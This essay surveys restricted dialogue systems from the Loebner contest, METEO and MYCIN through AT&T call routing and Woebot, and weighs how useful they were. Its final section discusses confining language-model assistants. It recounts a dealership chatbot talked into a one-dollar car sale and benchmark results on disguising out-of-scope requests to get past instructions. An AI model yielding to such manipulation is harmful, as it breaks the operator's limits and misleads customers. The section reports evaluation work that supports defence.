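The first Loebner contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, shows how much the ability to hold a restricted conversation can differ from general intelligence. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the event, at which Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, in which the judge may talk about anything, so they limited each conversation to a single topic and told the judges to avoid "trickery or guile".

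The ten judges were members of the public who answered a newspaper advertisement. Each judge spent about seven minutes exchanging typed messages with each of eight hidden partners, six programs and two people. The judges then ranked the partners from least to most human and marked the point in the ranking that they thought separated the programs from the people.

Judges mistook a program for a person eight times out of a possible sixty. Five of those mistakes involved the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub, two involved a program that talked about unhappy relationships, and one involved a simulated seven-year-old. Three judges also mistook a woman discussing Shakespeare for a computer, one of them because the judge thought no human would know so much about him.

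Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so a judge could take his program's nonsense for whimsy. Much of the time the program repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns changed, as ELIZA had done 25 years earlier, and it often got the pronouns wrong. The contest didn't require the programs to accomplish anything for the judges. Weintraub won $1,500, but fooling the judges was of little use to anyone else.

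Removing the topic limits did not change this. Wilks and Catizone's *Human-Computer Conversation* describes their program CONVERSE, which won in 1997, when judges could raise any subject. It had scripts on about 80 topics and tried to end its turns with a question so that the judge had fewer chances to ask one. This was a good way to seem human, but it would frustrate someone trying to change a flight.

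Shieber argues that the contest was badly designed because its organisers confused a domain with a task. Finance is a domain, while withdrawing money from an account is a task that a machine can do. The organisers restricted the domain but left the task, which was to converse like a person, as open as before. The distinction matters to anyone designing a restricted assistant, because changing the date of a booking, unlike the general subject of flights, has a result that the customer can check.

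Shieber also noticed that in competitions with properly restricted tasks, entrants used less and less sophisticated methods, such as spotting keywords and matching templates, because those methods worked. He thought this made such competitions poor science, and compared them to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, which people would have won every year by putting bigger springs on their shoes. For someone who only wants the restricted task done, the same observation can be encouraging, since simple methods were often enough.

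The chatbot Mitsuku is a more serious problem for the first premise. Smashing Magazine's *Chatbot UX* (2016) reports that it had talked with more than 5 million people, that 80 per cent of them came back, and that one user chatted with it for nine hours in a day. Mitsuku did no practical task and was meant only for entertainment and company. Those people evidently got something they wanted, so usefulness can't consist only of finishing tasks.

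A better version of the premise is that a system is useful if it serves the purpose people use it for. Resembling a person is part of that purpose when people want company, but not when they want to change a flight. Mitsuku does not count against the conclusion, because it had no general intelligence either.

### Listing what a system must know

An airline can list its flights and fees more easily than the everyday knowledge that customers assume it shares. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, used the example of a toy box in a playpen to show how much a translator relies on such knowledge. Colleagues who heard the example first suggested putting the missing facts into the machine, but he replied that the facts are endless. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than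 five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

Winograd schemas depend on this kind of knowledge too. In the sentence "The bag won't fit in the locker because it is too big," "it" is the bag. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" becomes the locker, although the grammar is identical. To get both right, a reader has to know how bags fit into lockers. Goldfeder and colleagues describe such sentences as a helpful measure of some aspects of intelligence, though not of whether a system is general. Bags and lockers are part of an airline's business, so a system restricted to air travel still needs everyday knowledge.

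Some researchers have called language understanding "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could fully understand language only if its builders had also solved the other central problems of AI. The term is modelled on completeness in computational complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class can be converted into it. Completeness in that sense can be proved, but "AI-complete" is only an analogy, because nobody has an exact list of AI's problems or a procedure for converting one into another. The idea is still plausible, because a program that could understand any sentence would need to know about things as varied as playpens, mortgages and jealousy.

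A restricted system doesn't have to understand every possible sentence. A program that translates weather bulletins may never encounter the sentences that show how difficult it is to understand all of English. Goldfeder and colleagues' point about planning is similar, since a problem can be intractable in the worst case but easy in the cases that come up. Bar-Hillel himself was willing to assume that sentences like the one about the playpen were rare in certain scientific texts.

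Large language models now handle most sentences of this kind, so nobody has to list facts about bags and lockers for an assistant built on one. The second premise matters mainly for hand-built systems.

### Weather bulletins

The best early evidence that a hand-built system could work in a small enough domain came from the machine translation of Canadian weather bulletins. In 1976 TAUM, a research group at the University of Montreal, delivered METEO, a program that translated these bulletins from English into French. The bulletins are written in a sublanguage, a limited form of a language that people use within one line of work, with its own vocabulary and sentence patterns. According to Kittredge (1981), METEO was the first system that could translate large quantities of unedited text and normally need no revision of its output.

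Thouin (1981) explains in *The METEO System* that the weather service's main computer interrupted its atmospheric simulations every five minutes to translate whatever bulletins had arrived. Macklovitch (1984) puts the output at more than 11,000 words a day, 365 days a year, which comes to about 4 million words annually. That is far less than the 276 million words the government's Translation Bureau translated in 1981–82, but enough to spare people a great deal of repetitive work.

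*From the Real World to Real Words* (2005) includes a typical weather bulletin that forecasts "variable cloudiness with flurries" and a "high near minus 7". The French version gives the last phrase as "max près de moins 7". In ordinary English, "high" can also describe a mountain or a person on drugs, but before a temperature in a forecast it means the maximum. The designers of a translation program can build in that meaning without including any information about mountains or drugs.

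The same paper reports that 89 per cent of the English sentences in its collection of bulletins had only one French translation. METEO had probably produced most of the translations, and a program that always translates a sentence the same way will make any language look regular, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how regular weather language is.

METEO's success did not extend far beyond the weather. Bar-Hillel (1962) had predicted that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even if limited to scientific and technological material. The same Montreal group went on to aircraft manuals, which are technical and specialised but have a much larger and more difficult sublanguage than weather reports. Isabelle (1985) describes the resulting program, TAUM-AVIATION, as still experimental and its output as normally needing revision, because the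 domain was too complex for results like METEO's.

Bar-Hillel had also explained why the remaining work is easy to underestimate. If many of the words in a 20-word Russian sentence have several possible translations, there may be tens of thousands of combinations. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves 4 with three possible translations each, only 3⁴, or 81, combinations remain, and the program seems to have done more than 99 per cent of the job. But the remaining four words are the hard ones and may take many times more effort than the other 16. He called this the "80% fallacy", borrowing the name from an earlier paper.

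The translation of some weather text remained hard to automate for decades. Canada's weather service issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins in the financial year 2022–23, averaging 55 words each. In CanadaBuys' *Request for Information*, the service says that a dedicated team still did much of the work of translating free-form text. This text covered the same subject as METEO's, but its wording was less predictable.

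This is a warning for dialogue systems, because customers don't follow professional conventions as forecasters do. They may also interrupt or change their minds, which the translation program never has to handle in a bulletin. Wilks and Catizone describe a Toronto program of the 1970s that answered questions about trains. If someone typed "The 6.15 to Vancouver?", it replied "Platform 6", correctly treating a noun phrase as a question about where to go. But such programs had vocabularies of a few dozen words at most, and one word in an unexpected place might leave them understanding nothing. Their designers, who could list the facts about trains but not all the ways people ask about them, never opened the programs to the public.

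One solution is to restrict what the user can say. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN asked questions in full English sentences but let the doctor answer only in single words or standard phrases, so it avoided most of the problem of understanding English. This restriction is reasonable for a doctor with laboratory results at hand, but a traveller who has just missed a connection may not accept it.

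### When users leave the domain

The third premise is harder to satisfy than the example of the shop assistant suggests. She can tell that a question about Brexit isn't about shirts because she has at least some idea what Brexit is. She has general intelligence, although her job uses only part of it. A bot that knows only about shoes has to recognise that a question isn't about shoes without knowing what it is about. McCarthy wrote that expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, usually don't recognise their own limitations.

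When METEO couldn't analyse a sentence, it automatically sent it to a human translator. This probably worked because the bulletins were so regular that an unusual sentence usually failed the analysis. But a customer's request can consist of familiar words and still be outside a system's scope, like the question about taking a father's ashes into the cabin. Only measurements on real conversations can show how often a system misreads such requests.

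The edge of a domain can be unclear even to people. Before the Loebner contest, Shieber and the other referees discussed what a judge could ask a partner whose topic was Washington, DC. They thought it odd to ask whether there were many marmosets in Washington but acceptable to ask whether there were many in the Washington zoo, though one referee thought even the zoo question was off topic. During the contest, a judge asked the Shakespeare expert why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried whether this was allowed, the expert gave her answer, "His brooding", and went back to Shakespeare.

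Limiting an assistant's tasks makes such cases somewhat easier. An assistant that can only change bookings has to decide whether the customer wants a booking changed, rather than whether a question is "about flights". If it can't tell, it can ask.

Handover also requires an employee to be available to take over. Facebook once ran an assistant called M that accepted almost any request, with employees ready to step in. Futurism's *This New Startup Is Making Chatbots Dumber So You Can Actually Talk* repeats a report in *Wired* that, according to unnamed sources, M never handled more than 30 per cent of requests by itself. If the figure is right, employees had to help with at least 70 per cent. Users could still be pleased with such a service, but that would hardly show that the software was useful. Restricting an assistant to one job, such as answering an airline's calls, can reduce handovers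 because most callers want to talk about flights.

McCarthy's draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) accepts that many impressive and useful programs need little common sense, but argues that until programs have some, people will have to use their own to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. A restricted assistant therefore depends on people with general intelligence. A designer decides what it should handle, a customer judges whether this is the right line to call, and an employee takes the conversations that go wrong. The owner may find this arrangement acceptable even though it requires paying the employee.

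### Mistakes that look like answers

MYCIN could give dangerous advice without any sign of a problem. In McCarthy's example, a doctor tells it that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over, because the diarrhoea also needs treatment.

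The program could not detect this because its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death. It wasn't designed to compare two patients either. Yet when doctors used it as intended, it scored about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

MYCIN was meant for blood infections and meningitis, not intestinal cholera, so the example is as much a failure to recognise an out-of-scope case as a mistake within the domain. The two look the same to a doctor, since both produce a confident recommendation in the usual format. When a doctor named a bacterium missing from MYCIN's knowledge base, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program returned "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but much safer.

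McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually can't detect when they have left it. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made the same complaint later in the 1980s. They argued that a program in an unexpected situation needs broad general knowledge to fall back on, and Lenat spent decades on Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. If they were right, a narrow program will always be unreliable near the limits of its scope. This is a serious objection to leaving a brittle program unsupervised, but it doesn't show that the program is useless well inside those limits.

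Bar-Hillel had found a less obvious danger in restriction itself. One way to improve machine translation was to use a special glossary for each field. In a chemistry paper, a certain Russian word will almost always have one English translation, so the glossary gives only that one. This makes the program accurate most of the time, but when the word means something else, the program still uses the chemical term. The result makes sense but is wrong, and the person who revises the English has no reason to suspect it.

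Whether a program's mistake matters depends on who is using the program. McCarthy judged that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. A doctor who knew about cholera would look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea, but a patient using the program at home might follow its advice.

McCarthy asked experts about selling MYCIN to doctors, and they disagreed. Some thought it would be fine if somebody kept its information up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it couldn't detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that part of their caution came from programmers' habit of thinking that users are idiots.

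### When the argument works

The first premise is conceptual. If "useful" means serving the purpose for which people use a system, no experiment could show that a booking assistant must also resemble a person to be useful. The second premise is partly conceptual, because a closed list such as a timetable can contain every fact of its kind, but whether customers' questions require only those facts is empirical. The third and fourth premises are also empirical, and may hold when doctors use a system but not when patients use the same system.

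It is easy to defend the conclusion that a restricted system *can* be useful, since it needs only one system for which all four premises are true. It is much harder to show that a particular system will be useful. The case is good when someone can check the result of the task, when users' wording is regular or the system can handle its variety, when a person is available to take over, and when mistakes are easy to see or undo.

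A system can fall a little short on one of these and still be worth having. Suppose that over a set number of conversations it completes *a* correctly, hands over *h* and gets *e* wrong without anybody noticing in time. If each success saves *v*, each handover wastes *w* and each unnoticed mistake costs *c*, the net benefit before running costs is:

net benefit = a × v − h × w − e × c

For example, out of 100 calls to an airline, a system might complete 70, hand over 27 and get 3 wrong. If each success saves £4 and each handover wastes £1, the benefit before counting mistakes is £280 − £27, or £253. The system is worth having if an unnoticed mistake costs less than about £84 on average. If the mistakes are wrong baggage fees that cost £40 each, the system still saves £133 overall. If they are missed flights that cost £300 each, it loses £647, even though it handled 97 of the 100 calls properly.

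The total also depends on whose gains and losses it includes. If the airline keeps the £253 and its customers pay for the missed flights, the system is useful to the airline but harms its customers.

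## What restricted dialogue systems achieved before large language models

From the 1970s onwards, researchers and companies measured either how often restricted dialogue systems completed their tasks or the consequences of their mistakes, but rarely both. None of these systems had anything like general intelligence.

### MYCIN

MYCIN's consultations were interviews in which a doctor answered numbered questions at a terminal. In one session, the doctor answered yes when asked whether the patient had recently had persistent headaches or dizziness, and yes again when asked whether anyone had observed abnormal neurological signs such as a stiff neck. The program then displayed a note that it would treat her spinal fluid cultures as connected with meningitis.

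The questions came from several hundred if-then rules, which researchers at Stanford had written with the help of specialists. To decide whether a particular bacterium was likely, MYCIN worked backwards, looking for rules that could establish this and then for rules that could establish their conditions. It asked the doctor for facts the rules couldn't supply. Each rule added a degree of certainty to its conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined certainty was 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.76. The program then chose drugs to cover the likely bacteria, allowing for the patient's age and allergies.

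An early evaluation of MYCIN, on blood infections, had gone well but was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from a computer. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) hid the source of the advice from the judges. A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and a uniform format, and sent them to eight outside experts on meningitis.

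| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

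MYCIN got the most acceptable ratings, 52 to the best specialist's 50, but with only ten patients that gap means very little. The trial does show that the program was about as good as the specialists at this task. The scores were all low partly because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

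The trial did not test MYCIN as a dialogue system. The consultations were run from tidy summaries, so no doctor could misread a question or leave out a symptom. No patient received treatment based on the program's advice. Yu and colleagues acknowledged these limits and listed doctors' acceptance, the effect on patients, cost and legal liability as open questions.

MYCIN never went into routine care. It ran on a large shared computer that few hospitals could access. It had no connection to patients' records, so a doctor had to type in facts that were already on file, and a session could easily take half an hour. Nobody knew who would be responsible if its advice killed someone. Better knowledge of bacteria would have solved none of these problems, and general intelligence wouldn't have solved most of them.

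### Five words on the telephone

In 1969 John Pierce, an influential critic of speech research, argued that speech recognition was futile because a machine would need people's knowledge of everyday life to understand what they said. George Doddington replied in 1980 that nobody needed a machine with that knowledge to get simple information over the telephone. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (1994), written at the American telephone company AT&T, concedes Pierce's point about understanding, but he overlooked how much a machine could do with a tiny vocabulary.

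AT&T's operators spent much of their time asking callers how they wanted to pay. AT&T automated this question with a system that recognised five answers: collect (the person who receives the call pays), calling card, person-to-person, third number and operator. In early trials, about 20 per cent of replies contained extra sounds or words, such as background noise or "I want to make a collect call please", so the engineers built a recogniser that could pick out the key word and ignore the rest. In later field trials, the system completed about 95 per cent of the calls that were candidates for automation. This figure excludes any calls AT&T considered unsuitable, so the share of all operator calls must have been lower. AT&T expected the system to handle more than a billion calls a year by the end of 1993.

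AT&T told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that callers could say "operator" at any point to reach a person, and that a person would also come on the line if a caller seemed to be in trouble.

The savings were large, though the figures are the company's own. The 1994 account values automating operator services at well over $100 million a year. Coughlin (2002), in *AT&T's new help service allows customers to speak freely*, gives a figure of up to $300 million a year. Much of this was presumably wages. According to USA Today's *DECISIONLINE* (1992), AT&T hoped to cut about 6,000 of its 18,000 long-distance operators. Callers got much the same service as before, but from a machine, which is why the 1994 account warns that people may have little patience with failures when the benefit goes mainly to the company.

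An even older success was Anser, which the Japanese telephone company NTT ran from 1981. Bank customers could check their balances by speaking digits and a few commands, 16 words in all. By the early 1990s, Anser was processing over 360 million calls a year for more than 600 banks. But only about a quarter of the customers chose to speak to it, and the rest used other means, such as a fax or a computer, so most of those calls are not evidence that spoken dialogue worked.

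### "How May I Help You?"

A five-word vocabulary works only if callers can be told the words. In *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues wanted untrained callers to answer an open question, "How may I help you?", in their own words. They made this manageable by restricting the outcomes. The system only had to choose among 14 types of request and an "other" category, which went to a human operator.

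This made recognition errors much less serious. If a caller said "I just made a call to a wrong telephone number" and the recogniser heard "long" instead of "wrong", the system could still use the phrase "I just made" as evidence of a refund request, because callers who said it usually wanted a refund. *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications* reports that the experimental system could classify 97 per cent of requests correctly even when it got 32 per cent of the words wrong.

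Real calls went less smoothly. Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2011), in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, analysed 4,692 conversations from trials on AT&T's live customer traffic. The system completed the caller's task in 67 per cent of them. In 43 per cent of exchanges the recogniser received no speech, because the caller was silent or spoke when it wasn't accepting input. When it did receive speech, it got the task wrong more than a third of the time. These figures are a much better guide to what callers experienced than the 97 per cent, which they don't contradict because they cover every turn of the conversation.

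Walker and colleagues divided the remaining third of the calls, which all went wrong, into three groups. In the first, callers hung up. In the second, a human agent who was listening to every call noticed a problem and took over. The third is the most worrying, because the system finished the call but did the wrong thing. One caller wanted to know how much his bill was, but the system treated this as a request to charge a call to another number. It asked him for one telephone number and then another, thanked him and completed the call. Anyone who checked only whether calls reached the end would have counted this one as a success.

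They also trained a program to predict, after two exchanges, whether a conversation would fail. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for assuming that every call would succeed. A company could use these predictions to transfer struggling callers to a person earlier, though it would also transfer some who would have managed without one.

AT&T began a national rollout in August 2001. By then the system listened for about 3,200 words related to telephone service and, according to the company, identified what callers wanted about 80 per cent of the time. It replaced a touch-tone system that could present callers with as many as five menus and 25 choices. AT&T told Coughlin that the new service saved about 30 seconds a call and that complaints about customer service had fallen by 65 per cent. The fall in complaints is impressive if the new system caused it, but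 AT&T may have made other changes in the same months. Many people would also have welcomed almost any replacement for the old menus.

### Recruited subjects and real callers

Booking a flight was much harder for these systems than placing a collect call. PEGASUS, an MIT program, let people book real flights by voice through an airline's reservation system. In *PEGASUS*, Zue, Seneff and colleagues report ten attempts by members of their own research group, who wanted the program to work, to book trips they needed to take. Seven succeeded. Experienced users took about five minutes, and first-time users took about 22. A mistake in one slot could spoil everything that followed. In one failure, the system booked the wrong return flight, and when the user started again, the airline's computer was left with two outbound bookings it couldn't reconcile. The other two users who failed ran into fare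 restrictions and gave up.

Researchers tested *Dialogos*, an Italian system for train timetables, on outsiders, but still had to give them a reason to call. In the first of three calls, 493 people followed a set scenario. Failures that the researchers blamed on users fell from 19.1 per cent in the first call to 12 per cent in the third, as people learned how to speak to the system. The system's own failures fell from 12.5 to 10.3 per cent and then rose to 16.8 per cent, partly because people had begun to ask about cities that weren't in its database, which designers are unlikely to include in a scenario.

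Let's Go, which Carnegie Mellon University opened to the public in Pittsburgh in March 2005, served people who had their own reasons to call. It answered the transit authority's telephone line at night, after the staff had gone home, and told callers when their bus was due. It needed little more from them than a starting point, a destination and a time. Over the following years it took well over 100,000 calls, many from people standing in the street, where speech recognition is especially difficult.

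Because the phone line served the public, researchers could compare its callers with recruited subjects. In 2007, Hua Ai, Antoine Raux and colleagues found that recruited subjects talked more and spoke faster, while real callers asked for help and interrupted the system more often. The Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010 made a second comparison, using several teams' systems on the same bus task. Speech researchers tried the systems first, and the three most stable then took calls from the public. A high completion rate among the researchers did not always predict a high one among the public. This matters when reading older papers, because most of their success rates come from recruited subjects.

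Let's Go also had an unusually low standard to meet, because no employee was available to answer calls at midnight. A caller who got the right bus time from a clumsy conversation was better off than one who got no answer. A wrong time could still leave someone waiting in the cold, but the line was worth having even at a success rate that would have been poor during office hours.

### Woebot

Woebot was a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment in which people learn to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Its developers wrote its messages in advance, and the user's replies determined which ones it sent. In a short daily conversation, it might ask about the user's mood, explain a common error in thinking and suggest an exercise.

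Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile published the first randomised trial of Woebot in 2017. They recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 who reported symptoms of depression or anxiety, and assigned 34 to Woebot and 36 to an electronic book about depression in students. After two weeks, depression scores on a standard questionnaire had fallen in the Woebot group but not in the other, a moderate difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety fell in both groups, so the trial is not evidence that Woebot reduced it.

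This is better evidence than most chatbots ever had, because it measures a change in the user's health and includes a comparison. But it is still weak evidence. Two weeks is a very short time to study depression, the participants rated themselves and knew what they had received, and Darcy had founded the company behind the product. The comparison with a book also can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of friendly daily check-ins.

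Judith Prochaska and colleagues (2021) tested a version of Woebot for people with drug or alcohol problems. They assigned 180 adults to either eight weeks of the program or a waiting list, and the Woebot group reported fewer occasions of substance use at the end. A waiting list is an even weaker comparison than a book, since people on it know they are getting nothing yet.

About 1.5 million people had used Woebot by the time its company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reasons were the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for authorisation. She added that AI was moving faster than the regulators, who had not worked out how to treat large language models. The closure suggests that a modest benefit in small trials was not enough to secure funding for the evidence a medical product requires. It is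 not evidence that the scripted program had stopped helping people.

### Assistants with no single job

Facebook opened its assistant M to a small number of people in California in 2015. Users could ask it to book a restaurant, send flowers or deal with a company's customer service, and contractors checked the software's replies or did the work themselves. Facebook planned for the software to learn from the contractors and take over, but according to an unconfirmed figure from *Wired*, they were still involved in at least 70 per cent of requests. Facebook closed M in January 2018.

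M's contractors did most of its work, as well as taking over when its software failed. This was to be expected, because M did not limit users to a fixed set of requests, as AT&T's system did with its 14 types. Each new errand could involve a different business with its own website, telephone line and rules, so automating one errand helped little with the next.

Apple's Siri (released on the iPhone in 2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) had no staff to step in when a request failed. They accepted questions about almost anything, but users soon learned which requests worked. Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen interviewed 14 users of Siri and similar assistants for their 2016 paper "Like Having a Really Bad PA". They mostly used the assistants for simple jobs such as setting reminders or checking the weather, often because their hands were busy, and were reluctant to trust them with anything complicated.

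Records of use in people's homes show a similar pattern. Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues (2019) examined 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa devices and 65,499 from 88 Google Home devices. The most common uses were playing music, searching for information and controlling household devices such as lights. By then outside developers had published tens of thousands of extra functions for Alexa. Shopping by voice hardly caught on. In 2018 the technology news site The Information reported that only about 2 per cent of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice that year, citing people briefed on internal figures. Amazon disputed the figure.

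Voice assistants like Alexa were still useful. Someone with dough on their hands could ask for a ten-minute timer and get one, and people kept doing so. The disappointment was over the assistants' narrow range and over money, since people don't pay much for a timer. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's devices business, which also includes products largely unrelated to Alexa, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

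### What the figures count

These systems' owners and designers used at least four measures of success, and a system can do well on one while failing on another. Suppose a telephone system takes 100 calls. It completes 67 correctly, 14 callers hang up, an employee takes over 14, and in 5 the system does the wrong thing without anybody noticing. (The 67 matches the "How May I Help You?" trials, but the other numbers are invented.)

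| Measure | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 67% | How long the calls took, and how bad the failures were |
| Calls that reached the end without an employee | 72% | The five callers who got the wrong thing |
| Calls kept from human staff | 86% | Those five, and the 14 who hung up |

A manager who looked only at the last row would think the system was excellent. The result in that row would even improve if the system irritated more callers into hanging up instead of asking for a person. This makes published figures of this kind hard to interpret. Speech Technology's *Improving Customer Service*, a trade article, credits an Amtrak system with handling 72 per cent of calls about train status, but that figure could include callers who gave up and checked the status elsewhere.

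Task success is the better measure, but it requires knowing what each caller wanted, so AT&T paid people to transcribe and label the calls. Even then, as Walker and colleagues point out, a hang-up is ambiguous, because the caller may be frustrated, dislike talking to machines, or have a crying child. Takeovers are ambiguous too, since some agents stepped in sooner than others.

Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, which describes a vendor's method, suggests following each call through to the employee and counting the seconds of staff time saved. This catches mistakes that the other measures miss. If a correctly routed call saves an employee 30 seconds and a misrouted one wastes 60, the benefit disappears once a third of calls are misrouted. But the method counts only the company's time, so it would record a gain even if a caller spent four minutes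 in a menu to save an employee 30 seconds.

User satisfaction is supposed to correct for this, but it can also conflict with task success. AT&T's designers tested greetings on 545 callers. A long greeting explaining that the caller was talking to a machine led people to make shorter requests, which are easier for a recogniser to understand. Adding a robotic voice shortened the requests further. But callers who heard these greetings were less happy with the service. Satisfaction is an even poorer guide when users can't judge the result. For example, a patient might like a program for its kind tone even though its advice is bad, and a doctor might dislike a program that gives correct advice.

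Health outcomes avoid that problem, but they take much longer to measure and depend heavily on what the system is compared with. MYCIN was never evaluated on health outcomes. Its 65 per cent measured experts' approval, not task success or patients' recovery.

### What the successes had in common

The clearest successes are AT&T's automated operator and its call router. Both recognised only a few intents, made mistakes that usually did little harm, and had a person to fall back on. The 1994 account from AT&T predicted that the first successful speech products would be simple, tolerate errors, and extend existing services. Extending an existing service gave AT&T millions of recorded examples of customers' habits to learn from, because customers had been asking operators for the same few things for decades.

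Of the three, keeping the consequences of errors small seems the hardest to do without. PEGASUS handled only one subject, but a wrong fare early in the conversation could ruin the booking. Designers can make some errors less harmful. In *Conversation Machines for Transaction Processing*, Zadrozny, Wolf and colleagues (1998) describe a banking system they built at IBM. It asked callers to key in the amount of a transfer and then confirm it before any money moved.

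Human backup mattered less when callers would otherwise have had no service, as on the Pittsburgh bus information phone line at night. But most companies were replacing employees who already did the job well, and unless they kept some of those employees, the calls that the system couldn't handle would have failed.

This record probably makes restricted systems look better than they are, because companies choose the easiest tasks to automate and seldom publish their failures. It is good evidence that such systems can be worth having, but not of what share of ordinary work they could take on. A restricted system's task can also disappear. In 1990 New England Telephone introduced a system that only asked callers which number they had just dialled, so that it could tell them why the call hadn't gone through. *The VOIS project in retrospect* (Ortel and Yashchin, 1993) reports that it handled 20,000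 calls a day at first. Within about three years the company had replaced most of the old switches that couldn't identify the number, which left the system with little to do.

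## How well a general model can be held to one task

AT&T's call router could only choose among 14 types of request, so it needed no safeguard against giving legal advice. An assistant built on a large language model could easily give such advice, so its owner has to restrict it to its task. In late 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar. The chatbot had no way to transfer a car, and no sale followed. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) mentions the case as a failure in a simple setting.

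### What each method restricts

Owners have five main ways to confine a model, and they restrict different things.

| Method | How it works | What it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The owner describes the job in the prompt | What the system says | The model may not follow them |
| Subject filter | A second program checks messages, and sometimes replies, before passing them on | What the system says | It misses some requests and blocks some good ones |
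| Fine-tuning | Engineers train the model further on examples of answering and declining | What the system says, and sometimes what it knows | Other behaviour may change too |
| Limits on actions | Ordinary software carries out only the actions on a list | What the system can do | The model can still make false promises |
| A smaller model | Engineers train a small model for the job, or cut down a large one | What the system knows | It may lack knowledge that the job needs |

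The first kind of limit failed for the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, but the fourth worked. Companies often combine several kinds of limit. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent with a general filter for harmful content, further filters for requests such as unauthorised product enquiries, and a handover to specialist staff when a customer seems vulnerable.

### Instructions on their own

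Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well instructions work without other safeguards. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for booking hotels. Each set described the assistant's role, listed what it should and shouldn't do, supplied a sentence for declining other requests, and gave examples.

Every assistant received 50 in-scope questions, which a language model wrote and three people checked. It also received 3,351 out-of-scope exam questions on subjects such as astronomy, anatomy and law, first in plain form and then disguised as the assistant's normal business. An ideal assistant would accept all the in-scope questions and refuse all the others. These are some of the results in English:

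| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
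| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Instructions alone could hold the best models of 2025 to one task fairly well, but a company that chose its model carelessly might get almost no restriction. Even the best scores don't guarantee that a model will stay on task. Lei and colleagues report another attack, whose details they withheld, that got assistants built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models to answer a programming question.

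Many of these failures would do little harm. If a bank's assistant answers a question about astronomy, the bank pays for a few words of text and the customer gets an answer. Lei and colleagues regard any such answer as a loss of control, because a model that misses an obvious limit can't be trusted with a subtle one. This suspicion is reasonable, but their test doesn't measure whether the same models also break more important rules.

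Early failures seem to make later ones more likely. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69 per cent of disguised questions at first, but only 3 per cent after it had accepted one. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 93 to 29 per cent, though it still refused nearly all undisguised questions. If the system can detect a likely failure, its owner could have it start a new conversation.

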